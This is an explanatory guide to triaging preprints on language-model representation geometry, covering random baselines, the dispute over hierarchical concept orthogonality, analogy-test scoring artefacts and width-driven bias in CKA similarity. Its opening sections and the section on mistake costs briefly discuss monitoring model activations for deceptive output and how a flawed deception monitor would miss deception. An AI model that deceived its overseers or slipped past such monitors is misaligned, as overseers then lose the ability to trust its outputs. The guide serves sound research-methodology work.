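# How alignment researchers should triage speculative preprints about representation geometry

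## What are representation-geometry preprints, and what does triage decide?

For each word or sentence it processes, a language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the model's representation of that text. Representation geometry is the study of the distances and angles between these vectors, the directions along which they differ, and the shapes they form together. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, or without it. Many recent preprints report a striking shape or direction inside a language model and draw conclusions from it about meaning, consciousness, or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them.

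Alignment researchers care about representation geometry because a developer could monitor a model's internal vectors, instead of having to trust its output, if those vectors reliably showed when the output was deceptive. But researchers don't have time to check every preprint that hints at such a result, so they need triage, a quick way to sort the preprints.

### From text to vectors

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a table that has one for every token in its vocabulary. (Researchers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole sentence, which some models produce by averaging its tokens' vectors.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at each position, partly by mixing in information from other positions, so that "bank" ends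 up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The vectors that the layers compute are called activations. The model uses the last of them to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

Training sets all the numbers in the table and the layers by repeatedly adjusting them to make the token that came next more probable. Nobody decides what each number in a vector should stand for, so if the vectors have any structure, researchers have to find it after training.

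Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the ideas. Suppose a toy model has these vectors: man (1, 3), woman (2, 5), king (5, 1), queen (6, 3). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

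The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Man and woman score 17 / (√10 × √29), or about 0.998, while man and king score about 0.50. Length doesn't affect the result, so doubling every number in a vector leaves its cosine similarities unchanged.

A direction is a step that makes the same change in meaning wherever it starts. In the toy model, adding (1, 2) takes you from man to woman and also from king to queen, so (1, 2) is the model's gender direction. Adding (4, −2) takes you from man to king and from woman to queen, and we could call that direction royalty. The two directions are at right angles, so a word can move along one without moving along the other.

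Much of the field starts from the linear representation hypothesis, a generalisation of this picture in which a language model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe it as an informal idea that earlier work had made precise only for concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female. They extended the mathematics to concepts without one, such as "is an animal". This let them describe a category as a polytope (a flat-sided figure such as a triangle or a pyramid), and they proved a relation between the hierarchy of concepts and the geometry of their vectors. They then tested the theory on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 model families, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. This is some of the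 more careful work in representation geometry, because it derived a prediction before testing it.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from representations. In the toy model, a probe could add the first number to twice the second. Man and king both give 7, and woman and queen both give 12, so any cut-off between those values separates the genders perfectly. A real probe learns its weights from labelled examples, and papers report its accuracy on examples held back from training. High accuracy establishes that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, stresses this difference between what a network encodes and what it uses.

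Probes need someone to choose a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set it learns during training. In the toy model, queen is a starting point (1, 3) plus gender (1, 2) plus royalty (4, −2). Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the original activation accurately and for using few features at a time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "flattery". The name is a guess about a pattern, made by a person or sometimes by another model, so it deserves caution. SAEs also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

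Steering changes a model's activations. Adding the gender direction to king, for example, gives (6, 3), which is queen. In a real model, a researcher adds some multiple of a direction to the activations partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with the text the model would otherwise have produced. Researchers often get the direction by averaging activations over two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. A change in the output is evidence that later layers respond to the added direction, though adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will change the output.

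### Four claims that often travel together

A hypothetical preprint takes a model's activations for twelve emotion words, reduces them to two dimensions for plotting, and finds that the points form a ring. The abstract concludes that the model has an inner map of feeling, with implications for AI safety. That conclusion contains at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The shape claim is that the vectors, measured as the authors describe, lie on a ring. It fails if random vectors or the flattening procedure would have produced a ring anyway.

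The next claim, the meaning claim, is that the ring reflects something about emotions. Psychologists have long arranged emotion words in a circle by how pleasant and how agitated the feeling is, and the paper might show that the model's ring follows the same order. A sceptic would ask whether some less interesting property, such as how common each word is, predicts the order equally well.

The use claim is that the model relies on the ring when it produces text. Plots and probes cannot settle this, because the ring may be a by-product that later layers ignore. Testing the claim requires moving an activation round the ring and checking whether the output changes to match the new position.

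The last claim, the stakes claim, is that the ring matters for safety because developers could use it to gauge what the model is about to do, or that it matters for consciousness because it is a sign that the model feels something. The geometry alone doesn't establish either. A gauge has to work on texts unlike those it was tested on, and inferring a feeling from a ring requires a theory of what feelings are, which no measurement of vectors supplies.

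Support for one of these claims does not by itself establish the next, and a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. A model might use a structure that researchers have labelled wrongly, in which case the use claim is true and the meaning claim is false. Similarly, a probe that reliably picked out deceptive answers would be valuable to a developer even if the model never used the direction the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists "estimand/claim mismatch", which means measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, among the field's basic failure modes. Its example is a paper that shows a simple probe can read a concept off the activations and presents this as evidence that the network computes the concept. The verb "represents" causes much of this confusion, since a reader can take it to assert the shape, the meaning or the use.

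### Why not wait for peer review?

Peer review takes months, some authors never submit, and a preprint gathers readers and citations in the meantime. Reviewers are also overloaded. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *The Story is Not the Science* that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose fifteenfold, from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. More than half of the increase came after 2020, when there were 9,467 submissions according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and ICML, the third big general conference, had over 24,000 that year. The only figure found for ICLR 2027 is a round 60,000 in a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), which is weak evidence. None of these totals counts representation-geometry papers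 separately, but they show how many papers compete for the field's reviewers.

The NeurIPS chairs say that recruiting at that scale makes it more likely that a paper goes to an inexperienced reviewer, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. AI tools add to the strain on both submissions and reviewing. In explaining its 2027 submission rules, ICLR complains of "paper-shaped objects", which people can now produce with AI even if they can't verify the main claims. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 in which the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used one anyway. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, so these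 violations are weaker evidence of bad reviewing than the 22.5% figure might suggest.

Reviewers also mostly judge the written account, a limit that adding more reviewers would not remove. Bai and colleagues point out that even when authors share their code, reviewers often lack the time or resources to run it. They built an AI evaluator for research on the inner workings of models and tested it on 30 pieces of work, 20 of them produced by AI agents. When the evaluator could run the code, it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Without the code, or without permission to run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. These figures are for an AI evaluator, but a human reader who has only the PDF is missing the same information.

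So a published paper still needs sorting, and acceptance at a conference is one more piece of evidence to weigh.

### The four verdicts

Triage ends in one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the reader does | What the verdict commits the reader to |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside | Stops reading, and neither cites the claim nor builds on it | Nothing; the claim may still be true |
| Note | Writes down the claim and the result that would change its standing, then moves on | A second look if that result appears |
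| Test | Runs the check most likely to break the claim | Hours or days of work |
| Rely on | Uses the claim as a premise in research or in a safety tool | Being wrong wherever the claim is wrong |

Triage gives each claim in a preprint its own verdict. With the emotion ring, a reader might reasonably rely on the claim about its shape after rerunning the authors' code, test the claim about its meaning, note the claim about its use, and set aside the sentence about feelings. Readers who give the whole paper a single grade tend either to reject a sound measurement because the last paragraph is silly or to accept the last paragraph because the measurement is sound.

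A claim's verdict depends on its correctness and its significance. ICLR describes reviewers as judging correctness by whether convincing evidence accompanies a paper's main claims, and significance by whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. Correctness is mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, while significance depends on a community's taste. For someone doing triage, significance is the narrower and easier question of whether they would do anything differently if the claim were true. If they wouldn't, the claim doesn't need a test, however doubtful it is. A claim that would change a great deal may deserve a test even on thin evidence, if the test takes little work.

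### What the mistakes cost

Taking a preprint too seriously wastes time. The human experts in the study by Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one piece of work, so twenty preprints at that rate would use up a working week. False confidence does more harm. Suppose a team builds a deception monitor on a direction that in fact tracks how formal the text is. The monitor will miss deception written in a register it doesn't flag, and the team will be less watchful than if it had no monitor. Papers that cite the original finding then spread the mistake to people who never read the preprint.

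The harm from dismissing a preprint too quickly is harder to see, because nobody keeps a record of discoveries that readers ignored. ICLR's figures for its 2026 meeting give a partial view. About a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review, which is a rough marker of newcomers to the field. The conference rejected a quarter of these submissions without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Many clearly involved poor or AI-generated work, but the organisers said that many others were excellent. A reader who skipped every unfamiliar name would save a lot of time but miss the excellent papers, and newcomers who heard nothing back might reasonably conclude that the field was closed to them.

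The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily someone can correct them. If a reader wrongly sets aside a preprint from a famous laboratory, other people will test it anyway and word of the results will spread. But an unknown author's preprint may never get another careful reader. When such a paper passes the quick checks and there is no time for the slower ones, "note" is a better verdict than "set aside" because it takes only a line in a file and lets the reader return to the claim if a later result supports it.

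## Would random data show the same shape?

The quickest way to check a claim about shape is to run the same analysis on random vectors. If they produce the same shape, finding it in a language model is no evidence about the model. The check usually takes a few lines of code, and for some common shapes a reader can work out the answer on paper.

### Right angles come free in high dimensions

Take two random directions in a space of n dimensions, and write them as vectors a and b of length 1. The angle between them doesn't depend on where we draw the axes, so we can turn the axes until a lies along the first one and becomes (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine of the angle is then simply b₁, the first number in b. This number is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all n numbers in b add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. Therefore:

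mean of cos(a, b) = 0, variance of cos(a, b) = 1/n

The typical size of the cosine between two random vectors is the square root of its variance, 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions that is 0.71. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has vectors of 2,048 numbers, so the typical size is about 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. The largest of 175,000 random cosines would be only about 0.1.

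If a preprint concludes that a model keeps two concepts separate because they are "nearly orthogonal", the result may be only what chance would produce. But a cosine of 0.2 in 2,048 dimensions needs an explanation, even though it looks small on a plot, because it is nine times the typical random size.

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is rarely true of a trained model. Its vectors usually vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 directions, random cosines would typically be about 0.14. A safer baseline is to shuffle the model's own vectors among the words, which preserves their overall distribution but breaks its connection with meaning.

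### Random groups make neat triangles

Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron. If the points are random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, the shape is also nearly regular. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos(a, b), and the cosine is close to 0 when the vectors are random, so every pair is about √2 apart.

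A more persuasive plot shows many words from each category gathered at that category's own corner. Random groups can do this too if the axes are computed from the same points that appear in the plot. For example, take three groups of 100 random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions and draw an axis through each group's average. Each vector lands at about 0.1 on its own group's axis, with a spread of 0.022, simply because it was included in that average. Vectors from the other groups land at about 0, with the same spread. The gap is 4.5 times the spread, so the plot shows three clean but meaningless clusters. With N vectors per group in n dimensions, the ratio of gap to spread is about √(n/N), so the clusters look cleanest when the groups are small and the model is wide.

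Plotting words that weren't used to set the axes shows whether the triangle is just a result of how the axes were set. These held-out words fall in the middle of the triangle if the groups are random, but in their own group's corner if the words in that group have something in common.

### Whitening changes the angles

Some papers measure angles only after whitening the vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector, then stretches or squeezes the cloud of vectors until its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

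In the toy model from earlier, the vectors were man (1, 3), woman (2, 5), king (5, 1) and queen (6, 3), and the cosine between man and woman was 0.998. Subtracting the average, (3.5, 3), gives man (−2.5, 0), woman (−1.5, 2), king (1.5, −2) and queen (2.5, 0), and lowers that cosine to 0.60. After the stretching step it is exactly 0, and the four words sit at the corners of a square. The gender and royalty directions run along its sides, so they are at right angles. But whitening turns the corners of any parallelogram into the corners of a square, so these directions would have ended up at right angles whatever their original angle.

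A real vocabulary has far more words than the model has dimensions, so whitening can't put every pair of word vectors at right angles. It still removes the large shared components that keep cosines away from 0.

### The dispute over animals and nonsense

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which the introduction described as careful work, won Park and colleagues a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop and an oral presentation at ICLR 2025. Critics argued that much of what it reported would also hold for nonsense, which makes it a useful case for thinking about random baselines.

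The paper concerns unembeddings, the vectors that a model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token. Park and colleagues reasoned that adding a good "animal" vector to the last activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. They proved that if such vectors exist, the animal vector is at right angles to the step from animal to mammal:

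ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

It is also at right angles to the step from mammal to bird. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a polytope with one corner for each category.

To test this on Gemma-2B, they whitened the unembeddings and took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for a direction along which a group's words sit close together and far from other words. The predicted right angles appeared, and LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results. When they subtracted the average but skipped the stretching, the right angles disappeared.

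They had argued for whitening in earlier work because it puts concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, at right angles. Stretching the unembeddings and applying the reverse change to the activations also leaves every output probability the same, so the outputs give no reason to prefer the original angles. A sceptic can reply that the outputs are compatible with many sets of angles, so they can't show that the whitened set is the one that matters.

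#### The critics' tests

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that the same geometry appears nearly everywhere. They reran the original paper's public code with the same settings on new word lists from ChatGPT. One set of lists sorted emotion words into categories such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five meaningless categories, each with roughly 100 unrelated things such as toaster, penguin and submarine. The meaningless categories produced the same kind of right-angle plots and neat corners as the animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when Gemma's unembeddings were replaced with random, untrained ones.

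The critics also gave a mathematical argument, which begins with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. There, whitening puts all the tokens at right angles to each other regardless of training. (Strictly, subtracting the average leaves k tokens at cosines of −1/(k − 1), which is negligible for a large vocabulary.) The full text of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens, a to f. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and calls a on its own a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, its dot product with lant is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. Blegg is therefore exactly orthogonal to lant − blegg, although neither word means anything. (The post uses the sum of a, b and c, for which this relation fails. The average matches Park and colleagues' scaling and repairs it.)

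Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the result is no longer exact, but the critics argued that made-up hierarchies should still satisfy the relations to within about 1/√n.

#### The authors' reply

Kiho Park, the first author, replied to the critique in a comment, starting with the emotion plot. The critics had taken the plot to show that joy and sadness, which ought to be opposites, were orthogonal, but they hadn't estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, ten times the typical size for random vectors. The two vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposite, perhaps because both lists consist of emotion words.

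A different question in the critique's full text is why individual joy words sit around 0 on the sadness axis and not on its negative side. Park and colleagues would expect this, because in their theory every word that lacks an attribute sits at 0. The remaining objection is practical, since if joy is at 0 on the sadness axis, subtracting sadness from an activation won't produce joy, and the vector is less useful for steering.

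On the main charge, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines", and a new version added several. One baseline replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This answers the simplest form of the objection, that everything is orthogonal in high dimensions. Two unrelated vectors p and c of equal length are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71, not 0.

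Another baseline kept the WordNet word lists but shuffled the unembeddings among the words. "Mammal" might then contain the vectors for dog, sandwich and running, but all of them would still belong to "animal". The right angles remained, so the shuffled hierarchy did as well on this test as the real one. An appendix to the paper explains this with algebra much like the blegg example. Every word in the child's list is also in the parent's, which is enough to make the parent orthogonal to the step from parent to child.

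They then broke the nesting by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that many of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosine for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0.

| Cosine between parent and (child − parent) | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, real parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
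| Shuffled vectors, real parent | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Real vectors, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

### What the split-data test settles

Random vectors should produce a shift of about −0.2. With plain averages, a child category with half as many words as its parent gives −0.24 under this split, and one with a third as many gives −0.19. The real vectors did not show this shift because animal words, unlike the words in nonsense categories, share a component that appears in any large sample of them and is much larger than the sampling error.

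Golechha and colleagues did not answer this test in their ICLR work. They repeat on their poster that random concepts follow the "exact same geometry", and in the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". In the full text, they discuss the original plots and a heatmap of cosines but not the split data. They are right about the plots and the measurement with all words, but their conclusion is too strong for the split-data result.

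The split-data test still leaves room for doubt about hierarchy, because a made-up parent of birds, furniture and cities might pass it. These are real categories, so each would have a stable vector, and after whitening the three vectors might well be close to orthogonal. If they were also of similar length, the blegg algebra would apply to them as it did to single tokens, and the made-up parent would pass. The right angles would then be evidence that the model has real categories, which is less surprising than evidence that it encodes how they nest. This calculation uses plain averages, and LDA might behave differently, so someone would have to run the test to find out. It would be a good check for a reader who wanted to build on the orthogonality claim.

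The polytope claim held up less well in the dispute. Park and colleagues define a category's polytope as the shape spanned by its members' vectors, so nonsense categories have polytopes too. Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length as well as a direction, and that in theory each category's words should gather at its corner, though in practice they scatter somewhat. But Park and colleagues plotted all the words, including the ones used to set the axes, so the corners would have looked tidy anyway. A commenter on the critique noticed the same problem in the critique's plots of nonsense categories and asked why anyone would expect them to look different.

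Held-out words provide better evidence. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that the concept's own words should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 with the real unembeddings and close to 0 with shuffled ones. A reader can therefore rely on the claim that a concept's words share a direction in these two models' unembeddings. The claim that right angles encode hierarchy deserves a "note", and the reader can set aside the polytopes.

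Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method only handles concepts that fit in a single token, so it can't relate "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simpler explanation of the geometry. They found that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that this association weakens roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They proved that, under an idealised version of this pattern, the directions along which word vectors vary most separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish.

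The prediction held in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from which words occur together, and Gemma 2B's unembeddings showed much the same pattern. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real, but the right angles are only approximate and the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchy. So a structure can beat a random baseline and still come from something as simple as how often words occur together.

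### Lobes and crystals in SAE features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) included random comparisons in their first analysis for only some of their claims. They studied the directions that SAEs learned from Gemma-2-2b and reported structure at three scales, which they named after atoms, brains and galaxies.

The brain-scale claim is that features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions, forming "lobes", such as one that is mostly active on code and mathematics. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active within the same 256-token stretch. They grouped the features by this record, without looking at their directions, and then tested in two ways whether the groups matched the geometry.

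In one test they grouped the features again, this time by direction, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. In the other they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On held-out features, it beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures are for the best of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, but choosing the best of five can't produce margins this large.

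These comparisons make it very unlikely that the lobes are a fluke. They don't show how strong the pattern is, because with thousands of features even a weak association can be many standard deviations from chance. They also don't show that the lobes work like regions of a brain, or that training the language model created them. Testing the role of training would take a comparison with an untrained network.

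The galaxy-scale claim is based on comparing the whole cloud of features with a perfectly round one, a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The real cloud is far from round. Its variance falls off as a power law from one direction to the next, most steeply in the middle layers, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. But a round cloud is a weak baseline, since there was little reason to expect a trained model's features to be spread evenly.

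To test whether the features cluster, they used a harder baseline, a Gaussian with the same variances and correlations as the real cloud. However, they estimated the real cloud's entropy (a measure of how spread out it is) from distances between neighbouring points and calculated the Gaussian's from a formula. Estimates from neighbouring points can be badly biased in many dimensions, so some of the difference in entropy may come from the estimator. Running the estimator on random points drawn from the matching Gaussian would remove that doubt.

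The atom-scale claim has no random baseline. It concerns "crystals", which are parallelograms and trapezoids formed by groups of concepts such as man, woman, king and queen, or Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. The authors' first search for crystals among SAE features found "mostly noise". They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations, such as country and capital, and found that irrelevant properties like word length were distorting the shapes. Using LDA to remove these distortions made the parallelograms much clearer.

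The clearer parallelograms after LDA may be a real discovery about the activations, but LDA finds directions that separate labelled groups, and with few examples in many dimensions it can separate random groups too. Shuffling the relation labels and running LDA again would show how much improvement to expect by chance. Even if the real labels gave a larger improvement, the claim about SAE features would remain untested, because the clearer parallelograms came from activations.

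## Could the measuring procedure have produced the result?

Even when a structure scores higher than random data, the scoring method can make it look much stronger than it is. The best-known case is the parallelogram of man, woman, king and queen. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularised a test in which a program takes the vector for king, subtracts man, adds woman and looks for the nearest word, which should be queen. Their set of 19,544 such questions became a standard test for word embeddings, and good embeddings scored up to about 75%.

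### The barred answers

The usual scoring code excludes the three input words as possible answers. In the four-word toy model, that leaves only queen, whatever the vectors are. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, so the rule narrows the choice much less, but it still matters a lot.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the arithmetic without the rule that excludes the input words as answers, using embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia. In 93% of cases the nearest word was the starting word, as if king − man + woman gave king. In another 5% it was the added word, which is woman in this example. The step from man to woman is usually too small to move the result away from king, so once the rule excludes king, the program may return king's nearest neighbour.

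Linzen tested how well word analogies could be solved without the vector arithmetic, by always answering with the nearest neighbour. On plurals, such as banana and bananas, this was right 70% of the time. Adding the offset in the wrong direction was still right 45% of the time. Across all 14 kinds of question, the arithmetic scored 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%. The offset therefore carries information, but much less than the 60% suggests.

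*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found the same tendency to return the starting word on a harder set of 98,000 questions. With the rule in place, accuracy fell as the words got further apart. It was 59% for inflections such as student and students, but 8% for derived words such as home and homeless. (The paper prints these as 0.59% and 0.08%, but they make sense only as proportions.) The rule can also exclude the right answer. If snow is to white as sugar is to something, the answer is white, which the rule excludes because it is already in the question.

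This matters most when researchers use analogies as evidence of prejudice. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) examined the widely repeated example "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". The unprejudiced answer is presumably doctor, but the standard code could never have returned it because it excludes the input words. When they changed the code to allow those words, the answer was doctor. The same change cut accuracy on Mikolov's questions from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues agreed that word embeddings contain human biases, which other methods detect better. They objected to treating an answer as a finding when the program could not have given the alternative.

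### What is real in the parallelogram

Later theory explains why the step carries information at all. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from how often words occur together. For a word i and a context word c, they define

M(i, c) = P(i, c) / (P(i) × P(c))

which is how often the two words appear near each other, divided by how often they would if they were independent. They then suppose that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and that each attribute multiplies M by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. Being royal might make "throne" twenty times likelier to appear nearby, for instance, for women and men alike.

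Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Queen differs from king by the same added amount as woman differs from man, so for every context word c:

log M(queen, c) = log M(king, c) − log M(man, c) + log M(woman, c)

Methods such as GloVe choose word vectors whose dot products approximate this table of logarithms, so the vectors form the same parallelogram. In the idealised model the parallelogram is exact, and the input words don't need to be excluded as possible answers. Korchinski and colleagues also showed that the parallelogram persists after adding random noise and after removing most of the vocabulary.

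The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies persist even if you delete every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as king and queen. Each pair fills only one cell of the table, and the relations of king and queen to all the other words remain. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the cells for these pairs in data from Wikipedia, accuracy hardly changed.

Real attributes don't act quite independently, and the model ignores words with several meanings. It still supports a modest version of the original claim, that word vectors contain consistent steps. These steps come from word co-occurrence, as Nava and Wyart found for the geometry of hierarchies. In practice, a step alone is often too small to reach the right word, so the result also depends on the scoring rule.

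### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A similarity score can have a bias built into its arithmetic. This is harder to notice than the rule in the analogy test, which was visible in the code.

Some arguments about alignment draw on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. The main evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

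Two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so researchers instead compare how close a set of inputs are to each other within each model. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give images to the first and the images' captions to the second, then check whether images with nearby vectors have captions with nearby vectors.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models across all pairs of inputs at once. For each model, it subtracts the average vector from every input's vector and makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long vector. It is a global measure, since distant pairs count as well as close ones. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is local. For each input, it lists the k closest other inputs in each model, and the score is the average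 share of inputs that appear on both lists.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models tend to get higher CKA scores even when they have nothing in common. Both their width (how many numbers each vector contains) and their depth (how many layers they have) raise the scores.

### Wide models look alike by chance

The numerator of the CKA formula can also be written as a sum of squared covariances, one for each pairing of a number in one model's vectors with a number in the other's. If the models are unrelated, each true covariance is 0, but an estimate from a finite sample of inputs won't be exactly 0.

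Suppose every number has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Write x_i and y_i for the two numbers on input i, and x̄ for the average of the x's. Then:

C_ab = Σ (x_i − x̄) y_i / (n − 1)

(Subtracting the average of the y's would change nothing, because the deviations of the x's add up to 0.) Hold the x's fixed. The y's are independent with variance 1, so the sum has variance Σ (x_i − x̄)², which is n − 1 on average. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives 1/(n − 1) as the average of C_ab². Squares can't cancel out, and the table has d_x × d_y entries, where d_x and d_y are the two widths. Therefore:

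expected sum of squares = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides a measure of the variation two models share by a measure of each model's own variation, but the division doesn't remove the effect of width. For two unrelated models of equal width d, compared on n inputs, the chance level is about d/(d + n − 1), according to the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

Neighbour overlap behaves differently. If the models are unrelated, each of the k names on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, since the second list contains k of the n − 1 other inputs. The width doesn't come into it. Here are both chance levels for 1,024 inputs and k = 10:

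| Width of both models | Chance CKA | Chance mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

A CKA of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance for the narrowest models and below it for the widest. Real vectors are spread unevenly, which usually makes the chance level lower than the formula gives, so these figures are a reason for caution, but subtracting them from a score would usually overcorrect. The problem was still serious in the Platonic comparison, where the widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number.

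Width also inflates CKA when the models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for random vectors with a shared component, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the true similarity. In a very wide space, the vectors for different inputs are nearly at right angles, so each model's table has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which makes any two such tables look the same.

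### Deep models get more chances

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues, like many others, compared all the layers and reported the highest score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, the reported score is the highest of 768.

The best of many scores is higher than a typical one even if the scores differ only by luck. With independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 768 comparisons give fewer than 768 independent chances of a high score, but deeper models still get more chances.

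To bound the effect without assuming independence, let M be the number of layer pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread. If the chance of one score exceeding μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), then the chance that any of the M scores does so is at most M times as large. This leads to

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound rises slowly with M, but it adds to a chance level that width has already raised. The project page illustrates this with unrelated data and 128 inputs. Width contributes 0.669 and the search over layers adds 0.156, for a CKA of 0.825 between models that share nothing.

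### Shuffle first, then take the maximum

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which repeats the whole analysis after scrambling the link between images and captions:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the true captions and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, apart from a few accidental matches. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
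3. Compute all the layer scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 200 times with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the 201 maxima, including the true one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
6. Subtract the threshold from the true score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, report 0.

For example, a true score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 give a calibrated score of 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. The p-value is the share of the 201 maxima that are at least as high as the true one.

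As with shuffled word vectors, the scrambled data keeps the widths and uneven spread of the real data. Using one shuffle for all the layers also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. The order of the steps matters because the threshold must be the same kind of number as the reported score. If you corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest score, you would still be picking the highest of many scores that vary by chance. Gröger and colleagues tried this on unrelated data and found that the scores still rose with depth.

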